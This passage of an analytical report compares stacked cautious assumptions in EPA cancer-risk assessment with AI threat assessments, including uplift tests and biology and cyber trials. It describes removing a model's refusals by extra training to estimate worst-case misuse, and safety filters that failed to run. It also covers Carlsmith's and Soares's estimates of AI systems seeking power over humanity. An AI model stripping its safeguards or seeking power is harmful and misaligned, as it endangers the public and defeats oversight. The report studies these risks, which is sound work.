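That happens at the 95th percentile. If both errors are equally harmful, they balance at the median. The mean is best only when the harm grows with the square of the error, although Finkel wrote that it is the sensible choice when larger errors do more harm. A simpler reason to use the mean is that the expected number of cancers a rule prevents is proportional to it.

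Finkel's reading also provides an argument against stacking. Three equally uncertain inputs at their 95th percentiles give an estimate with a 1 in 456 chance of being too low. Using that estimate implies that an underestimate is 455 times as bad as an overestimate. With five inputs, the ratio is about 8,500. Nobody chose those weights, and they depend on how many uncertain steps the calculation has. Finkel's argument can justify using a high percentile of the final risk, but not of every input.

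The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes a similar approach by Talbot Page, who in 1978 compared the harm from wrongly clearing a dangerous substance with the harm from wrongly restricting a safe one. If the first mistake is 19 times as harmful, a restriction is worthwhile once the chance that the substance is dangerous exceeds 1 in 20. Page thought that wrongly clearing a substance was the far worse mistake for most environmental risks. That is easy to accept for food colorings, which people can do without, but harder for a pesticide if farmers would replace it with a more dangerous one.

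Finkel added that costs can be exaggerated too. In 1974 an industry study claimed that a proposed workplace limit on vinyl chloride would force makers of PVC to raise prices by about 80 percent or shut down. By April 1975, after a court had upheld the rule, the major producers expected a rise of about 5 percent. If compliance costs were generally overstated 16-fold, as in this case, and risks only 10-fold, a regulator who weighed the two would regulate too little. But this is a single example that Finkel picked, and he acknowledged that nobody had systematically compared predicted costs with actual ones.

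### Best estimates that depend on one tumor

Finkel also argued that best estimates can be unstable. As evidence, he used the pair of hypothetical animal experiments that differed by a single tumor, which he took from Dennis Paustenbach, one of the critics. At a dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day, the best estimate of the risk is about 1 in 1.7 million from one laboratory's data and 1 in 10,000 from the other's, a 174-fold gap, while the upper limits differ by only 25 percent.

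This is a strong objection to using the best-fitting curve, but Nichols and Zeckhauser had asked for the expected value, which is more stable. As a rough check, if each laboratory's risk is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and its upper limit, each expected value is half the upper limit, so the expected values differ by 25 percent, just as the upper limits do. Finkel himself wrote in his National Academies appendix that an assessor has to explore the high end of the range before calculating a mean, because the high end influences the mean so much.

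Finkel conceded that the stability of upper limits can hide real differences between chemicals. A regulator setting a limit may want a figure that hardly changes when one more rat gets a tumor, but a figure that responds to the data helps in judging which of two chemicals is worse.

### Which risk to tackle first

Finkel argued that ranking errors are common whichever summary figure assessors use, and that ranking two risks by their upper bounds can reverse the order given by their means or medians. The following example shows such a reversal, using lognormal risks in arbitrary units.

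| | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical C | 1 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Chemical D | 0.4 | 1.07 | 4 |

An agency that ranks risks by upper bounds would control D first, and one that ranks them by means would control C first. If the two cost the same to control and expose the same number of people, controlling C should prevent more cancers, though there is a 28 percent chance that D is more dangerous. D may be the better choice for further research because less is known about it.

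Some ranking errors are therefore unavoidable, but their frequency depends on which figures assessors use to rank the substances. Suppose that substance A's median risk is twice B's, and that each risk's 95th percentile is ten times its median. Ranking the substances by their medians gives the right order about 64 percent of the time. If assessors instead multiply A's median by 2 and B's by 10, the ranking reverses and is right only 36 percent of the time.

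Finkel suggested that assessors also report the uncertainty in the ratio between two risks. In this case, the 90 percent range runs from A being 13 times less dangerous than B to 52 times more dangerous. An official who saw that range would know not to rely much on which risk ranked higher.

In his appendix, Finkel proposed that the EPA keep its level of caution roughly constant across assessments and also calculate central estimates "for use in ranking exercises only." He thereby conceded most of what Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted for ranking.

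### Where a high figure is enough

Both sides of the National Academies dispute accepted cautious single-number estimates for screening, where an overestimate leads to unnecessary work. If multiplying cautious assumptions produces an estimate 53 times the mean risk, a chemical with a mean risk of 1 in 50 million will fail a screen set at 1 in a million.

Overstating risk in a screening assessment is reasonable if someone then does a more careful assessment. If nobody does, officials may use the screening figures to set priorities. The figures are unreliable for this purpose because they exaggerate some risks more than others. An assessor can also clear a dangerous chemical at the screening stage by overlooking a route of exposure that adds more risk than the cautious assumptions allow for.

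### One number or the whole distribution

The two sides disagreed most about what officials should see before they set a limit. Finkel wanted the EPA to choose the most cautious theory that scientists considered plausible, then report the uncertainty in its numerical inputs. Roger McClellan and Warner North, who wrote the opposing National Academies appendix, wanted officials to see the full range of possible results, including those from rival theories, and the probability of each. They argued that when officials receive a single cautious number, the people who chose the assumptions have already made a policy decision.

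An industry coalition compared EPA estimates to absurdly long estimates of the time a taxi takes to reach Dulles airport, outside Washington. Finkel replied that most people would rather be ten minutes early for a flight than ten minutes late, so they need a cautious estimate. McClellan and North thought that a traveler would prefer fuller information, such as being told that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20 percent chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes and a less than 5 percent chance of taking over an hour.

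A calculation supports McClellan and North. Allowing 60 minutes instead of 30 cuts the chance of missing the flight by about 15 percentage points. If a missed flight is as bad as ten hours of waiting, the lower risk is equivalent to 90 minutes less waiting, which justifies the extra half hour. If another plane leaves in two hours, the lower risk is equivalent to only 18 minutes less waiting, so allowing 30 minutes is the better choice. A single cautious travel time would not be enough to make either calculation.

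Finkel objected that if officials started from central estimates and added their own margin of safety, the results would be haphazard. This is true if the margin is fixed, because ten times the median is the 99.97th percentile for a risk whose 95th percentile is 3 times its median, but only the 84th for one whose 95th percentile is 44 times its median. The objection doesn't apply to what McClellan and North proposed, because an official who can see the whole distribution doesn't need a fixed margin.

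Their proposal was harder to carry out than to defend, because someone still has to decide which theories to include and how likely each one is. Nichols and Zeckhauser had warned that giving officials a wide range without probabilities would leave them to make scientific judgments. They called their own expected-value method a long-range goal, because the only probabilities available for some steps were experts' opinions. In 1994 McClellan and North knew of no full analysis of this kind for any major regulatory decision.

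Finkel also appealed to the law and to public opinion. The Clean Air Act required "an ample margin of safety", and in 1987 a federal court ruled that, because risk assessment is so imperfect, the EPA's administrator could set a limit below the level already judged safe. The ruling supports cautious limits, but under it the administrator adds the margin after estimating the risk, which fits McClellan and North's division of labor at least as well as Finkel's.

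The evidence on public opinion is also mixed. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* reports survey results in which people overreacted to a novel threat and warns that following such reactions could divert money from larger, known risks.

Officials setting a limit can best justify caution by openly choosing a high percentile of the final risk distribution. If the law calls for balancing costs against cancers prevented, they can choose the mean instead. Neither choice requires an upper bound at every step of the calculation.

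### Reporting rules up to 2007

In 1995, Congress considered bills that would have required agencies to use central estimates of exposure instead of conservative assumptions. Viscusi and Hamilton report that many opponents saw the bills as a thinly veiled attempt to weaken regulation.

OMB returned to the issue in 2006 with a draft bulletin for all federal agencies. A National Academies committee reviewed the draft the following year in *Standards for Risk Assessment*. In the draft, OMB called for a range of plausible estimates whenever an agency quantified a risk. If the assessment supported a regulation, the range had to include a central or expected estimate where possible. OMB also wanted health risk assessments to follow the standard in the Safe Drinking Water Act where feasible. Under that standard, an agency describes the population each estimate covers, the expected or central risk,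 the upper or lower bounds, the main uncertainties, and the supporting studies.

The committee agreed that a single estimate can mislead, but objected that OMB treated "central" and "expected" as synonyms. An agency could report either a median or a mean as its central estimate without the reader knowing which, and the two can differ as much as they do in Finkel's example of the toxicologist. The committee also warned that relying on an average for the whole population does not protect children or sick people if they are more vulnerable than most.

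It also gave an example where a range would not have helped, because NASA engineers designing spacecraft air systems wanted a single exposure limit as a target. NASA set its limits at levels thought to be protective and explained the uncertainties in the supporting documents, without reporting a range or central estimate.

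## How AI threat assessments stack assumptions

AI developers usually compare a model with a limit they set in advance, much as the NASA engineers wanted a single exposure level to design to. Before a release, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic describes its threat models, which are chains of steps by which a person or an AI system could cause serious harm. It then tests the model's uplift, which is how much the model raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task, and decides whether the result exceeds the limit. The testers deliberately make many pessimistic assumptions. These assumptions compound only if someone multiplies them together, and most developers don't.

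### The cautious assumptions

Testers often measure what an AI model can do without the refusals and separate filters that block many dangerous requests to commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model released in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1, which has safeguards and is available to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company describes as having none. Anthropic tested for catastrophic risks on Mythos 5.1. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it further until it refused almost no unsafe requests.

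Testing without safeguards overstates what an ordinary customer could do with Fable 5.1, but it is realistic for gpt-oss, because people had already published "uncensored" versions of other open models. Safeguards on closed models can also fail to run, as happened to Anthropic's bioweapon filters on contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

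The OpenAI researchers also assumed a skilled and determined attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialized training data and has a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They took this role themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. OpenAI's risk threshold for biology concerns novices, so the researchers noted that their expertise helped them estimate an "upper bound" on what a novice could gain. That bound may be realistic, because one skilled group could alter the model and post it online for novices to use.

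A third assumption is that success on a test means success in the real world. Wallace and colleagues assumed that test scores alone determine how much a model adds to the risk, though most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps where an attacker might get stuck. In cybersecurity, however, they took a poor score as strong evidence that a model lacked essential skills, but did not think a good score guaranteed that it had reached the danger level. Similarly, on a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy to separate strong models.

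Assessors may also assume weak defenses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study for the research organization SaferAI. They left out new defenses that companies might adopt in response because they thought attackers would probably take up AI faster. A related assumption is how many times an attacker can retry. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

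Finally, a company may act as if a model has a capability because it cannot rule that out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections against biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The company could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with a basic science background build such weapons, though it had not shown that the model could.

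Anthropic seems not to apply this rule to every threshold. In September 2026 it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. If the company treated every capability it could not rule out as present, even modest uncertainty might have put the model over the higher threshold too. How cautious the rule is depends on how much doubt counts as failing to rule something out, and neither statement gives a number.

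### When nothing is multiplied

OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss shows how these assumptions affect a yes-or-no result. The question was whether the model reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form questions about these threats because it refused to answer. After the extra training removed the refusals, it beat the experts' score of about 20 percent. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

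Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered model with o3, an OpenAI model the company had already judged below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on hacking tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

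Cautious assumptions make a negative test result more convincing. A model that stays below the risk threshold after experts have removed its safeguards and retrained it will probably stay below it in ordinary use. But if a model crosses the threshold, that result alone doesn't show whether it would also cross under milder assumptions.

Suppose a model crosses the threshold only if three assumptions all hold: the attacker is an expert, the safeguards fail, and the test reflects real attacks. If each has a 30 percent chance of being true and they are independent, all three hold less than 3 percent of the time. Anyone estimating how likely the scenario is has to multiply these probabilities, even though the tester did not. Testers can partly address this by dropping one assumption at a time and checking whether the model still crosses the threshold. Wallace and colleagues reported scores before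 and after the extra training, which allows some of these comparisons.

A "no" is also only as good as the attempt to find the worst case, and they listed several ways in which theirs might have fallen short:

- Their training data were limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws.
- Their tools were simple, while other researchers had got better results by having a model delegate tasks to copies or helpers.
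- They did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

The comparison with o3 was also closer in some tests than in others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, found that the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average. Knowing that o3 is below the threshold doesn't establish how far below it is, so it is hard to say how much stronger the attacker's methods would have to be to change the conclusion.

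A threat model can also leave out a route to harm, much as early pollution assessments left out vapor from hot showers. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems doing AI research (METR 2026). METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up this research substantially before automating all of it. More pessimistic assumptions about full automation would not have covered harm from that earlier acceleration. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

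The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models requires developers to quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps in the tests, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The firm says developers must also compare each risk with tiers fixed in advance and estimate how much their safeguards reduce it. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI law, in a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*.

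A stated margin is closer to what Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted, because people outside the company can argue about it. But a developer could still count the same doubt twice by testing without safeguards to allow for their possible failure, then adding a margin for the same possibility.

Risk ratings in words are harder to check than numerical ones. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 (the risk from the model's own unwanted behavior) as very low. In September it rated the corresponding risk of catastrophic harm from Mythos 5.1 as low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Greater uncertainty can raise the mean and the 95th percentile of a risk estimate while leaving the median unchanged, so the new rating may be sensible even if Anthropic's best guess stayed the same. But readers cannot tell from the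 word "low" whether Anthropic meant the median, the mean or the 95th percentile.

### Models that multiply the steps

Murray and colleagues criticize threshold decisions because they measure a model's abilities and leave the risk itself unmeasured. A company cannot then say how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether it reduces it enough. Their alternative is closer to a cancer risk estimate:

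expected harm per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per successful attack

They built nine such models, covering attacks from simple phishing emails to espionage by powerful states. For each one, they first used past incidents and industry data to estimate the harm without useful AI. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems up to a given difficulty in two sets of computer-security tests.

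The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of several probabilities. The researchers divided each attack into tactics from a standard list of 14, such as getting into a network, moving between its computers and stealing data, and assumed that the attacker has to succeed at every tactic in the model. If an attack has three tactics, with chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the overall chance is 0.28. Each number after the first has to be the chance of success given that the previous steps worked, because an attacker skilled enough to break in is more likely than average to manage the next step.

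Two of the assumptions are deliberately unfavorable: attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, and defenders don't improve. Murray and colleagues note that a later version could include the chance that attackers get past the safeguards as another factor. If only a quarter of them managed it, AI would add roughly a quarter as much harm. The researchers left this factor out because recent reports suggested that determined people could get most of what they wanted from current models.

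For the other inputs, the researchers asked experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two extremes. They fitted a curve to each set of answers and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. This avoids the usual stacking because they don't multiply all the highest plausible values together. The design uses two pessimistic assumptions and realistic ranges elsewhere, so it happens to resemble the Safety Case Forum's advice to set about two inputs high and the rest at their means.

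The simulation also avoids the underestimate that can result from multiplying best guesses. People's best guesses tend to be the single most likely value, which for a skewed quantity can be far below the mean, as in Finkel's example of the toxicologist.

Other parts of the design could understate the harm. The researchers fitted curves with a fixed maximum for attackers, attacks and damage. Each maximum can be higher than the expert's highest plausible value, but the simulation cannot produce a disaster beyond it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a long tail of rare catastrophes, and suggest modeling these separately. They also allow only one path through each attack and do not cover entirely new kinds of attack.

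Another limitation was that human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine risk models, ransomware against small companies. The researchers had approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight risk models, the researchers prompted an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and had one human expert look for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, which both groups assessed, the AI's estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. If all three quantities were 70 percent lower, their product would be about one thirty-seventh as large. In the full ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's.

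The AI's answers also made current systems appear to reduce expected harm in two of the nine models, espionage and ransomware against large companies. It reasoned partly that AI tools might slow attackers down or mislead them. But it also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowers the mean. If damage is lognormal with a median of $10 million, cutting the 95th percentile from $200 million to $50 million lowers the mean from about $52.5 million to $16 million without changing the median. Some of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore have come from overconfident answers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

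### An invented example

The following example shows what would happen if an assessor multiplied upper bounds in a model like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 10 | 50 |
| Share who use the AI model | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance that its help brings success | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chance that defenses fail | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Harm per successful attack | $10 million | $200 million |

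None of the values in the last column looks absurd alone. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, the possible summaries of the yearly harm are:

| Summary | Yearly harm | Multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Median (all medians multiplied) | $120,000 | 1 |
| Mean | $4.0 million | 34 |
| True 95th percentile | $9.4 million | 78 |
| Stacked estimate (all 95th percentiles multiplied) | $960 million | 8,000 |

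The stacked estimate is about 100 times the true 95th percentile and 240 times the mean. By the percentile formula, the chance that the harm exceeds the stacked estimate is about 1 in 2,800. Spending $100 million a year to prevent this threat would seem a bargain under the stacked estimate, but it is about 25 times the expected loss based on the mean.

Using medians would also be a serious mistake, because most of the expected harm comes from the less likely cases in which several inputs are high.

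Harm per attack accounts for nearly half of the spread in the result. Setting only that input at its 95th percentile and the other four at their means gives about $15 million, 1.6 times the result's true 95th percentile. An assessor who wants a cautious figure without running a simulation would get much closer this way than by raising all five inputs.

### Caps and shared causes

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, which limits how far an assessor can exaggerate them. An input with a median of 0.02 can be raised by a factor of 50, but one with a median of 0.7 can be raised by a factor of only about 1.4. Murray and colleagues relied on this limit when they decided not to ask experts about steps that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time without AI. Raising the probability of such a step to 1 would increase the result by at most 18 percent.

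The cap makes little difference to the invented example, where all the upper bounds are already below 1. Lognormal curves allow probabilities above 1, and the curve for failed defenses has about a 2 percent chance of producing one. Capping all three probabilities lowers the mean by about 6 percent and leaves the stacked estimate unchanged, so the gap between the two widens slightly.

The cap of 1 on probabilities matters more as AI systems improve. Suppose a better model raises the three median probabilities to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. Even setting all three to 1 would then inflate the result only sixfold, compared with 80-fold for the upper bounds in the original example. If all three probabilities really were 1, only two uncertain inputs would remain, and the stacked estimate would be 3.3 times the true 95th percentile. But the estimate would be less exaggerated mainly because the threat would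 be worse, with median harm at $100 million a year.

Shared causes also narrow the gap. A more capable model could attract more users, help them succeed more often and get past more defenses, so an assessor who underestimates its ability will probably set several inputs too low. The next table repeats the invented example with the logarithms of every pair of inputs equally correlated.

| Correlation | True 95th percentile | Stacked estimate ÷ true 95th percentile | Percentile of the stacked estimate |
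|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.4 million | 102 | 99.96 |
| 0.25 | $43 million | 23 | 99.4 |
| 0.5 | $140 million | 7 | 98.2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the stacked estimate is still too high, but a simulation that assumes independence is too low by even more. It gives a 95th percentile of $9.4 million, when the right figure is about 15 times that. Correlation also raises the mean, though lognormal curves exaggerate the increase because much of it comes from combinations in which the probabilities exceed 1.

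Murray and colleagues deal with shared causes in two ways. They ask for every estimate at a stated level of AI ability, so the inputs in one simulation run cannot assume different levels. They also take all the inputs in a run from the same expert, which preserves the possibility that a more worried expert is right about everything. Suppose one expert gives the value 1 for each of four factors and another gives 3. Their products are 1 and 81, which average 41. If the simulation mixed their answers at random, each factor would average 2 and the product would average only 16.

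### Long chains of low probabilities

Multiplying probabilities can also make a risk look too small. If an event requires six steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, its overall chance is 26 percent. An assessor who underestimates each step by a quarter, putting it at 60 percent, gets an overall chance of less than 5 percent, which is less than a fifth of the correct figure.

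Nate Soares accused Joe Carlsmith of an error like this. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigned probabilities to the premises of an argument that AI systems will cause a catastrophe by gaining power over people. His main version has six premises, and a shorter version has three, all by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
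2. Building such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do, but that still look attractive to use.
3. Systems of the second kind take power from humanity on a catastrophic scale.

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 percent, though he later raised it to more than 10 percent. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives the three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent.

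Soares argued that the format itself tends to give low answers, because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50 percent. An argument with n steps then comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three steps and about 1.6 percent for six. He called this the "multi-stage fallacy". Anyone can also lower the estimate by adding steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which covers similar material, separately lists the claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems. Adding a claim like that at 50 percent would halve the estimate.

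The direction of the bias depends on the true probabilities. Carlsmith gave the example of someone winning the lottery and shortly afterward being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Guessing 50 percent for each of the three events would produce an estimate that is far too high. Hedging toward 50 percent understates the overall probability only when the true conditional probabilities are mostly above 50 percent, and much of the two men's disagreement was about whether they are.

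Soares also thought the steps had common causes. If the first few come true as predicted, whatever caused them probably makes the later ones likely too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each of three steps has a 90 percent chance in a dangerous world and a 10 percent chance in a safe one. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. The correct probability that all three happen is about 36.5 percent, because in the dangerous world they usually happen together. The first step has a 50 percent chance, the second has an 82 percent chance if the first happens, and the third has an 89 percent chance if the first two happen. People who forget to raise the later probabilities will get too low an answer.

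Carlsmith agreed that doubt should shrink in the later steps, and was considering a change to one premise of the longer version. He thought that if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, full loss of human control might be more likely than he had allowed. But he did not think everything was correlated. How hard it is to make AI safe seemed to him mostly unrelated to how soon powerful AI arrives. He also argued that an assessor should make any important common cause a premise instead of avoiding multiplication altogether.

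Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about whether survival or catastrophe should be the outcome that requires a long chain of conditions. Carlsmith had restated his argument as a case for survival, but in that version humanity survives if any one of several things goes well, so the chance of survival was still about 95 percent. Soares offered a chain in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent, humanity has a 22.5 percent chance of surviving. Carlsmith made the good objection that people might survive without all three. Soares similarly objected that a catastrophe might happen without all of Carlsmith's premises, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up most of the risk.

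The format seems to explain only part of the gap between 5 and 77 percent. When Soares quickly estimated the six-step version, he got 69 percent, so doubling the number of steps lowered his answer by about a tenth. Carlsmith got about 5 percent from both versions, whereas putting every step at 50 percent would have made one answer eight times the other. Carlsmith may have adjusted one version to match the other, and Soares noted that 5 percent is close to the geometric mean of those two answers. But most of the gap comes from what they believed about AI, including how suddenly dangerous abilities would appear and whether a smaller disaster would lead governments to act.

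## Trials, forecasts and incidents that test AI threat assumptions

Researchers can test some of the narrower assumptions in threat models, though no experiment can show whether AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. One such assumption is that a model with high scores on biology tests can help an untrained person do laboratory work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by a co-author of the main trial. If test scores determined the added risk, as Wallace and colleagues assumed for gpt-oss, novices with such a model should do far better than novices without one.

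### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory without instructions or human help. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

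Four people with AI help completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with AI lowering the success rate from 6.6 percent to 1.6 percent, raising it to about 17 percent, or anything in between. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

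Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. Like a study of workers that finds no extra cancers, the trial mostly sets an upper limit on the size of the effect.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in the trial, including a warm-up in measuring liquids and a test that counts RNA molecules. Their model accounted for differences in task difficulty and in people's general laboratory skill. They estimated the uplift for a typical task at 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86 percent chance that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered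 in advance. People with AI help also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish.

An assessor could easily misuse the upper limit of 2.62 by applying it to each of three tasks and multiplying, which gives an 18-fold uplift for the whole sequence. That is almost eight times the upper limit of 2.35 that the same statistical model gave for the core sequence, where its central estimate was 1.32. The 18-fold figure is also impossible, because 55 percent of the internet group already succeeded with the cells, and 2.62 times that is 144 percent.

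### Skilled people succeed at several steps

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes the chance of completing the core tasks as the product of the chances for each task. That is correct only if each later chance is conditional on the earlier successes. Multiplying the overall success rates gives the wrong answer:

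| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| The three multiplied | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| People who completed all three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The product is too low by a factor of 2.6 in one group and 5.5 in the other. This is partly because participants had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the virus figure already includes the first task. But multiplying only the last two tasks still gives 2.9 and 2.2 percent. The rest of the gap is probably because some participants were good at laboratory work in general. With four and five successes, some of the gap could also be luck.

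These counted results illustrate Soares's point about common causes and bear on a familiar argument for reassurance. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if a weapon takes seven steps and each has a 50 percent chance of working, the whole plan has a less than 1 percent chance, and help with a few steps will not change that much.

The arithmetic is right for a group with a 50 percent chance at every step, regardless of how earlier steps went, but not if 50 percent is an average over groups of different ability. If half of all groups succeed at each step 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent, about 24 percent complete all seven steps. Olvera is writing about unskilled people, for whom the low figure is more plausible, and she notes that experts do better within their own specialties.

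The same multiplication can make modest help look important. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50 to 70 percent, the overall chance would rise from 0.8 to 8 percent. Raising only three of the steps would bring it to about 2 percent. Whether AI helps with one step or most of them therefore matters more than how much it helps with any single step.

### What kind of worst case the trial was

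Some features of the trial favored the novices. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the models ran without the safety filters that block dangerous questions. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and get past the filters, so the low success rates are more reassuring than they would be if the trial had included these obstacles.

Other features of the trial worked against the participants. They could not study outside the four-hour sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. Their AI training lasted four hours, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. METR points out in its post that a trial like this measures the model's ability and the user's skill together, so it may understate what a practiced user could do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

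Their result concerns the average novice, whereas Wallace and colleagues looked for the most a skilled attacker could get out of a model, so both studies can be right. A developer that wants to know whether AI makes a few people dangerous needs evidence about the most capable users, and a trial with nine successes in total provides little of it.

Tests on a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from 2026, tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and exercises and found they were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. The study was small. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, and 47 people with scientific training did the tasks that required programming. Together, the two experiments suggest that, for mid-2025 models, it was cautious to assume that test performance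 carries over to the laboratory.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

How long that remains true depends on why the novices failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. In that case, better chatbots might not help much. Or the models' advice may have been bad, which newer models could correct.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth co-author, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which analyzed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. It examined the DNA task, in which, by the original count, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials and only 12 of them had then succeeded. That suggested that about four in five failed because they lacked the manual skill.

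But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of them used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, so they could not have succeeded. Of the other 29, four used the right pieces with the wrong method and 12 succeeded. Counting only those 29, the success rate at the practical step may have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21.

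| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| People with a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the practical step | 21% | 41% |

If the 31 people with unworkable plans had received correct advice and then done as well as the others, about 25 of the 77 (32 percent) would have succeeded, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. This estimate of what better models could do is optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues agree that nobody can know how the 31 would have done with correct advice. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

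A week earlier, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a protection, since the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio has an interest in people taking these threats seriously, but the recount supports part of the argument. An assessor who took the first trial at face value and entered a 21 percent chance for the practical step would have set that input too low, and might have thought that it needed no margin because it was measured.

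No one has published a comparable trial of 2026 models in a physical laboratory, so we can still only guess how better advice affects finished work.

### Help for hackers

A cybersecurity trial had a similar result. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps people below expert level carry out cyberattacks. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 participants three simulated attacks to complete, with half of the participants working with AI and half without (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026).

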